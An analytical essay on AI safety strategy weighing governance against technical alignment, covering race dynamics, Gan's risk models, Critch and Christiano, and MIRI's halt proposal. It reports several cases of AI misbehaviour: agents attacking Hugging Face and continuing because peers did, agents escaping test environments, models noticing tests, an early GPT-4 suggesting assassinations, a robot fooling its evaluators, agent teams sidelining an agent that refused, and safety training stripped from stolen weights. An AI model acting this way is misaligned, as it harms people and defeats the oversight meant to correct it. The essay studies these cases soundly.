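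Safety training can reduce a model's performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which safety training disrupted the reasoning of models built to work through problems step by step. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such research, argues that the evidence does not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) changed a model's behaviour only at the tokens that matter for safety. They needed 100 harmful examples, less than 1% of the data that earlier methods used, and their models lost very little on five tests of general ability. Their models also did well on seven standard safety tests, but a method that does well on those might still not stop an agent from escaping a test environment.

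### How the speed of the race changes both numbers

Changing one number in the formula and assuming the other will stay the same gives misleading results. A cheaper method raises d as well as a, because more developers are willing to use it. A slower race raises a by giving researchers more time, and it may also raise d, since a delay is less of a disadvantage to a developer when its rivals are also moving slowly.

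How much the extra time helps depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would cut this risk to 40%.

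If research were only half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, the risk after the same pause would be about 57% under Gan's formula. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%, because the existing model would be in use for an extra year. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

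The effect of a pause also depends on what the company does during it. In Gan's scenario, a developer can give its capability researchers' computing power to safety research or give all its computing power to customers. Safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast in the first case.

Better safety research can also make companies speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another paper by Gan, models three racing developers that choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers didn't change speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But because hurrying is now less dangerous, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The model may exaggerate this effect because it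 ignores revenue from customers, so developers can take computing power away from customers without losing revenue.

In that model, better research still lowers the overall risk unless it makes companies much less careful. In the example with a = 0.5 and d = 0.4, an advance that raised a to 0.6 would reduce the chance of safety if it also pushed d below one third.

### What companies decide for researchers

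Developers decide how much computing power and how many staff their safety researchers get. Leaders can later change these decisions, as Jan Leike's complaint about the Superalignment team's computing power suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority.

Safety knowledge may not grow in proportion to the computing power spent on it. Gan assumes that a developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, and that spending all of it would make safety knowledge grow only about 2.7 times as fast. If returns diminish like this, the share of computing power a company spends on safety is a poor measure of what its researchers achieve, and staff and access to models may matter as much as computing power.

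Some research is hard to do without a developer's help. For example, researchers can't build detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour if the developer lets them see only the model's answers. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says that such detectors may fail if researchers train them on invented examples instead of the model's own bad behaviour. The best examples may be in a company's private incident records. Anthropic also lists work that it would like to see but lacks the capacity to do, so a company that takes an interest in a problem may still leave it to outsiders with less access.

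Governments can fund some alignment research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the Alignment Project, which funds research. It also describes tests whose findings developers use to improve their safeguards. However, outside funding helps less if it pays for work that companies would have done anyway to improve their products. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies may present a more capable model as a safer one by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. To find out whether a safety budget buys any extra safety, researchers need tests on which a model does not improve just by becoming more capable.

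### What research gives to decision makers

Managers need measurements to decide whether to release a model. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment measurements focused on "relatively surface-level properties", which it thought were enough for the chatbots of the time but not for future systems. It asked what would make a company comfortable releasing a model that could do extreme harm but generally behaves well in the laboratory.

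One difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, researcher Neel Nanda praised Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could show that a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, managers would know not to trust the result. Interpretability could also settle some disputes inside a company about how likely a serious attack is.

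Rivals also learn from published measurements. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish proof of a dangerous ability. The warning helps people defend themselves, but a rival may infer that the developer is further ahead than expected and speed up. Developers with a valuable lead therefore stay silent more often. Voluntary warnings still reduce overall risk if a developer's only reward for publishing is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, because it then publishes only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Paying developers to publish warnings can remove this guarantee.

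Research could also help companies and countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. Nuclear inspectors can tell power station fuel from bomb material by how enriched the uranium is, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of whether its chips had done permitted or forbidden work.

Technical substitutes exist mostly as prototypes or proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 ways to build controls into or around chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters, are still in research and development. A cryptographic proof could show that an output came from a particular model while keeping the model secret, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which doing this was roughly 500,000 times slower than running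 the model normally. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that interpretability cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident inspectors, and an AI that reads a company's code and reports only violations. Small experiments would be very hard to detect, and about half of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Larger experiments are easier to find, and researchers often need them to learn whether an idea works in a big model.

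Countries may also hesitate to work together on safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that the work could reveal secrets or help a rival build more capable AI.

### How alignment research could raise risk

Alignment research can make AI more dangerous if companies respond to it badly. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe several ways this could happen. They still think alignment research is extremely valuable, and that people can reduce these problems enough to keep it that way.

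A more obedient model is usually a better product. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers, which made it more useful, and a company can use the revenue from such a model to train a more capable one. Safety research can also produce ideas for building stronger models. One group wrote that its work on helping models handle longer texts "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental help matters much, because many people are already trying to make AI more capable. They advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces danger more than it increases usefulness, such as ways to detect deception. Companies, however, have less reason to adopt a method that doesn't improve their products.

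Alignment research can also make managers confident too soon. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. An alignment method might also work on current models and fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been lucky that Microsoft did not do more to align its Bing chatbot in 2023, because the chatbot's strange behaviour alerted the public without doing much harm. But companies can't count on early failures being harmless, so outside audits and a way to withdraw a model after release are safer protections against false confidence.

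Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a model is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Take the developer from the start, which is worth $50 billion and can earn $2 billion from a launch that might cause $500 billion of damage. Its own expected loss depends on the chance of an accident:

| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected loss | Expected damage to society | Developer's choice |
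|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $50 billion | Waits |
| 2% | $1 billion | $10 billion | Launches |
| 0.2% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Launches |

Research that lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 2% leads the developer to launch, even though the expected damage is five times what the developer earns. The launch becomes worthwhile for society too if research lowers the chance to 0.2%.

The valley exists only if the developer would otherwise have waited. If it would have launched at a 10% chance of an accident anyway, because it feared a rival or didn't believe the estimate, the same research reduces the expected damage from $50 billion to $10 billion. A regulator could also remove the valley by blocking releases that are too dangerous for the public. A rule that made the developer pay for all the damage could do the same if the developer had enough money or insurance, because it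 would then launch only when the chance of an accident was below 0.4%.

### Whose aims an aligned system serves

A system that does exactly what its developer intends can still do great harm if the developer intends something harmful. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system obeys. For example, a government that wanted to watch all its citizens would find an aligned system more useful than an unreliable one. Some philosophers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what is morally right, which would rule out such cases, but people would first have to agree on what is right. In *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano treats making a system do what its operators want as only one part of "making AI go well".

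The developer also chooses how far a system should obey its users. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later to refuse harmful requests. When a tester of the earlier version posed as an activist who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The earlier version served this user's stated aim better than the version OpenAI released.

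Someone who steals a model's weights can change whose aims the model serves. Guest and colleagues cite 2023 work in which researchers with access to language models' weights removed most of the safety training for a few hundred dollars, using ordinary computers. A company that aligns its model carefully but protects the weights badly could therefore end up handing a capable system to someone else.

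Even the term "the developer" can be ambiguous. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and most of the staff threatened to leave, a system trained to obey OpenAI would have needed a way to determine whose instructions counted. Alignment research could not have answered that question, because the people involved disagreed about who should run the company.

The staff could influence the outcome because OpenAI needed their work. If aligned AI systems did most of that work, a chief executive would have less reason to fear employees refusing or leaving. A developer could train its systems to refuse some orders, including orders from the developer itself. But someone would have to choose which orders, and a system that wrongly resisted its developer would be harder to correct.

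## Whether to put governance or technical alignment first

Most people in AI safety think the world needs both good governance and alignment research, but they disagree about which should get the next researcher, million dollars or year of political effort. Some expect both to fall short and want governments to stop the development of the most capable AI.

### The case for governance first

*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* is a forum post by sammyboiz addressed to effective altruists (EAs), who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Sammyboiz argues that a company may not adopt a safeguard that outsiders find, because the time and money it takes would put the company behind rivals that skip it. The post also argues that outsiders can't study the best models, which only frontier developers have, and that much alignment research brings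 the danger closer by making AI more capable.

These are good reasons to choose alignment projects carefully, but they don't show that the research is useless. A company's own researchers can study its models, and outsiders can look for methods cheap enough that companies would want to use them.

In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that alignment makes us safe only if the people who control AI are reliably responsible and no disaster arises from the combined effects of many systems. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want and still leaves us in danger of nuclear war. He wants governments to build expertise, companies to become more accountable and societies to prepare for disasters. He also says that describing the danger as a technical problem is convenient for AI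 companies, since the solution they propose would make them very rich and powerful.

Casper thinks that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, is very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time, and he takes this as a sign that alignment methods are probably good enough already. But if only one developer in ten followed the best practices, and the practices achieved nothing, only about one catastrophe in ten would start with such a developer, so a small share doesn't show that the practices work.

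The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Casper that humanity can avoid extinction only if nobody ever builds superintelligent AI, or if somebody invents adequate safety practices and everyone who matters follows them. He pointed out that inventing better protection against dangerous viruses isn't a waste of time just because some laboratories study them without enough protection. One group can make the protection cheap and easy to use while another campaigns for laboratories to use it.

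Events since 2025 are also evidence that alignment is not yet good enough. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) quotes one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, its peers were taking part and they should continue.

Großmann still wants society to invest in institutions now, for more theoretical reasons. He doubts that anyone can define a single target for alignment, because people's values conflict and change. He also cites proofs that no general procedure can certify how a complex system will behave in every situation. He thinks even a well-aligned system could do harm. For example, a small group of hackers might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software, unless an AI assistant explained the software, interpreted some logs and adapted some code. Each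 request could be acceptable by itself.

Großmann acknowledges that the proofs concern the worst case, and people rely on many machines that nobody has proved safe. Institutions come with no guarantee either, so the lack of a guarantee for technical alignment is not a reason to prefer them. He also argues, more practically, that waiting for a complete solution to alignment could delay measures that would already help.

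Success in alignment could also make governance more urgent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk that people will misuse AI catastrophically. They think misaligned AI could be catastrophic too, and that some alignment methods could avoid increasing the risk of misuse, so they don't conclude that researchers should stop. But they regard good governance as essential.

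The boldest argument for governance is that enough coordination could prevent disaster even if nobody ever solved alignment, because people could agree not to build the dangerous systems. One critic of interpretability research made this argument and added that no amount of interpretability would prevent disaster on its own.

### The case for technical work first

An agreement not to build superintelligent AI has to last for as long as somebody could build it. Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts it in practice, because "forever is a very long time". An agreement with a 98% chance of surviving each year would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. The best reply is that even a temporary agreement can be worth having, because ten extra years could be enough for researchers to find an alignment method.

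Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2022 forum discussion that building a superintelligent AI that doesn't kill everyone was far harder than the political problems around it, and that nobody had a plan for doing so. If he is right, a well-intentioned company that builds superintelligence is no safer than a careless one that does, because neither has a method that works. He also suspected that people went into governance because it looked easier, and that many of them did not understand the technical difficulty. But he allowed that better governance could help the world make use of an unexpected technical breakthrough.

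A well-meaning company without an alignment method can still wait, and governments can make its rivals wait too. Yudkowsky's suspicion about motives can also be applied to people who choose technical work. Casper thinks the AI safety community concentrates on alignment partly because it is full of technical people, who are trained to solve well-defined problems. Yudkowsky and Casper may both be right about why people choose their jobs, but we can't infer from this which jobs are more useful.

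A commenter on Casper's essay offered another defence of technical work. If we can control AI systems much more capable than people, the commenter expects them to help us solve most coordination problems, so today's institutional troubles will become obsolete within a few decades. Casper thinks it unlikely that AI will become powerful enough to displace ordinary institutions. Even if the commenter is right, today's institutions will still have to govern the companies that build the first such systems.

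### When progress on one helps the other

Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2020 that people should work on both governance and technical alignment. He thought progress on one sometimes reduces the need for progress on the other. For instance, the cheaper a safety method is, the less companies need an agreement before they will use it.

At other times, progress on one makes the other more useful. A technical way to verify an agreement could persuade rivals to sign it, and a better understanding of competition could show researchers which dangers to work on. The a × d formula captures only cases like these, where the two help each other, since it makes a better method worth more when companies are more likely to use it.

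How to divide a budget between governance and technical alignment depends partly on whether progress on one can replace progress on the other. If it can, it makes sense to spend on whichever is cheaper to improve. But if each needs the other, neglecting one wastes much of the money spent on the other.

Byrnes denied that technical researchers generally think a technical solution would be enough. He said that practically all the ones he could think of talk about governance and competition all the time. Casper answered that he was judging people by what they worked on. But a researcher can work on alignment because of their skills and still think governance matters more. One technical researcher who joined the discussion was in this position and gave almost all their donations to governance.

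### Critch and Christiano on aligned systems that compete

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of their businesses. At first, each board regularly checks that its AI chief executive is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the companies down, so one board after another drops them, although each would prefer that every company kept them. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, stop needing people, and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on.

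Paul Christiano replied that the systems in this story are not aligned. An aligned AI chief executive would warn its board about the approaching disaster and help it seek an agreement with other companies. It could also compete for resources while letting its shareholders decide what to do with them, which he thought would require it to give up very little. He thought coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems is much like coordination among people, and that improving cooperation between existing people and institutions was therefore generally more valuable than technical research on how AI systems interact.

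Critch thought alignment was a matter of degree, and that Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. The AI chief executive in Critch's story obeys its board's instruction to hurry and makes slightly worse decisions as a result. Small imperfections matter when there are many decisions. A system that decides correctly 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without a mistake.

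Critch and Christiano agreed that both alignment and cooperation would help, but disagreed about what an additional researcher should work on. Critch pointed out that technology companies already want their systems to do what they are told, so he would have the researcher study how companies and countries can bargain with one another. He said he would change his mind if the biggest companies stopped trying to align their systems. Christiano answered that people in Critch's scenario give up some alignment to stay competitive, so research that reduced this tradeoff would help there too. They left open how reliable a system has to be before companies deploy it, partly because company plans are confidential.

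Some evidence suggests that aligned agents can become less aligned when they work together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. One task was to raise a regional bank's profits. A real lender had done this through discriminatory lending, which led to a $355 million settlement. The teams met the business goals better but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely.

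With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing the task more often, but 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. In the teams, if one agent refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

This supports Critch's view that a group of systems can behave worse than its members would alone. But the agents worked together for one organisation, whereas Critch worried about rivals. Christiano could also reply that the team is itself a misaligned system, which calls for more alignment research. That reply works better for a team than for an industry, because a company can test a team of agents and switch it off, but nobody has that authority over the systems of competing companies in several countries.

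### The case for stopping

MIRI did alignment research for years but began moving towards policy in mid-2023. If the technical problem is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, researchers need far more time, and only governments can give it to them. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI said "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out MIRI's case in more detail. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would later use it to halt work on frontier AI until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher compare this with three alternatives and rate the risks of each:

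| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

If these ratings are right, making companies somewhat more careful would not be enough, because they would still be building systems that nobody understands or can reliably control. But the ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt. They also assume each scenario has already happened, so they leave out how likely anyone is to bring it about. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of achieving a halt, and a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10%. The campaign lowers the overall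 risk by two percentage points, the same reduction as a modest safety law that was certain to pass and cut the risk to 48%.

Karnofsky's objection to one company pausing alone doesn't apply to a halt that binds everyone, but a worldwide halt would need much deeper cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed so far. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. Großmann objects to treating alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all, because new uses of AI would keep creating new dangers. An Off Switch could still appeal to people who oppose a halt today, because it would let governments stop later if the evidence became more worrying.

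### How much each failure contributes

A technical failure and an organisational failure can both be fully responsible for the same harm, so it can be misleading to argue about priorities by asking what share of the danger comes from each, as people sometimes do. For example, if better alignment alone or better monitoring alone could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, each failure was responsible for all the damage, and the shares add up to 200%.

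Other disasters may need only one kind of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that someone can misuse a system that follows instructions perfectly, so making it more obedient would not prevent the misuse. It adds that a misaligned system may do little damage if it has few permissions and people supervise it well. These cases are a reason not to neglect governance, but they don't show how common each kind of disaster will be.

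### How far extra effort would help

A large problem is not always the best one to work on, because extra effort may make little difference. *Success without dignity*, an older essay on avoiding an AI takeover, argues that effort is most valuable when things could go either way. The essay compares the chance of success to an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Suppose a project improves the odds of success by a tenth. If the chance of success is 50%, the project raises it by about 2.4 percentage points. If the chance is only 2%, the same project raises it by about 0.2 points, or a twelfth as much.

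Some of the disagreement between people who are equally worried comes from different views about which approach could still work. People should work on governance if they think governments might still act but alignment research is nearly hopeless in the time available, and on alignment if they think a technical breakthrough is possible but governments will never act in time. In 2022 Yudkowsky was deeply pessimistic about both, so he would have expected little from an ordinary project of either kind.

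### How many people already work on each

An extra person usually helps more in a field where few people already work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy, forecasting and campaigning. A 2022 estimate put these numbers at 300 and 100.

If doubling the number of people in a field halves what each newcomer adds, then, other things being equal, a newcomer in 2022 would have achieved three times as much in non-technical work as in technical research. By 2025 that advantage had fallen to 20%, so the argument for choosing non-technical work because it was neglected had become much weaker.

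The true change was probably smaller. The analysis also estimates that the non-technical field grew by about 30% a year, which would imply roughly 230 people in 2022 instead of 100. Readers found other problems with the counts. One said the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. Another, who worked at a Cambridge centre that the list counted as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

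Most of the non-technical group don't study how AI companies make decisions. The list has five people under whistleblower support and one under "watchdog". Others do related work under broader headings, including SaferAI's staff, who score safety frameworks. Still, the governance of AI companies may be much more neglected than AI governance in general.

Both groups are small compared with the industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She describes companies' investment in safety roles as a rounding error next to their spending on more powerful systems. Recruiting new people could therefore matter more than moving existing ones between the two fields.

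Headcounts also don't show which skills are scarce. An April 2026 review of hiring projected that fellowships in technical AI safety would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with several hundred in policy. Technical teams had plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Policy organisations wanted experienced political operators and people who understood both policy and the technology.

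### What has to come first

Legislators and diplomats can't build an Off Switch quickly, so they would have to start before most people agreed that they needed one. Dafoe doubted that anyone could write a workable plan for international control of AI many years in advance. He still wanted people to try, because they would gain expertise and the trust of decision makers. He estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from such benefits rather than from its findings. If he is right, governance work has to begin early even when its first proposals are likely to fail.

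Some technical work also has to come before governance. Countries are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't verify, and a regulator can't require a test that doesn't exist yet.

The best order depends on when very capable AI will arrive. Suppose researchers need six more years to find an adequate alignment method. If very capable AI is three years away, the method will be ready in time only if governments delay the AI by at least three years, and they have to act before it arrives. If very capable AI is ten years away, the method will be ready four years early, and governance mainly has to make sure that companies use it.

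The difficulty of alignment also affects which kind of governance is most useful. A commenter on sammyboiz's post argued that governments should prepare to delay AI if alignment is hard, and concentrate on preventing misuse and war if it is easy. The commenter thought the evidence suggested it was easy, because the language models of the time followed instructions and did not resist being shut down. This evidence looks weaker after the agents' escapes in 2026.

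The researcher Wei Dai noticed a related gap when he saw a small sample of private documents by governance researchers, who seemed to assume that a company could build safe and competitive AI if it invested a reasonable amount in safety. The main task was then to make companies invest. Some technical researchers thought no feasible investment would be enough and that the world would have to slow down or stop. People with such different assumptions could all support "governance" but want different laws.

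The table shows how the two uncertainties combine:

| | Alignment is fairly easy | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives within a few years | Get companies to use existing methods, and prevent misuse | Gain time through limits on training or a halt |
| It arrives much later | Write lasting rules on misuse and military use | Fund long-term research, and build ways to verify a future agreement |

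Nobody knows which of these cases we are in. Work that helps in several of them, such as better monitoring inside companies, is therefore a safer choice than work that helps in only one.

### Who is choosing

For an individual researcher, personal skills may matter more than the general argument about which field should come first. A gifted mathematician who dislikes politics will probably achieve more in alignment than in lobbying, even if governance is more important overall. Researchers can also choose technical problems whose solutions would help governance, such as how to verify what a data centre is doing.

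An employee of a frontier developer can affect whether the company uses the safety methods it already has. An engineer who persuades managers to monitor every internal model might prevent more harm than one who invents a slightly better monitor. But the engineer needs managers who will listen, or a safe way to report the problem if they don't.

A funder can pay for both kinds of work, so it has to decide where the next grant would change the most. Critch's argument matters here because a charity adds little by paying for research that companies would fund anyway, and a grant to a watchdog that criticises those companies may change more. A funder who thinks very capable AI is close should also be wary of projects that take ten years to produce results.

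Legislators can't invent an alignment method, but they can fund research, protect whistleblowers and make rules that bind every developer in the country. Some of these measures are useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. For instance, under a law like the one Amodei outlined, legislators would not have to decide in advance how hard alignment is, because evaluators' reports would help the government judge when to block a training run.
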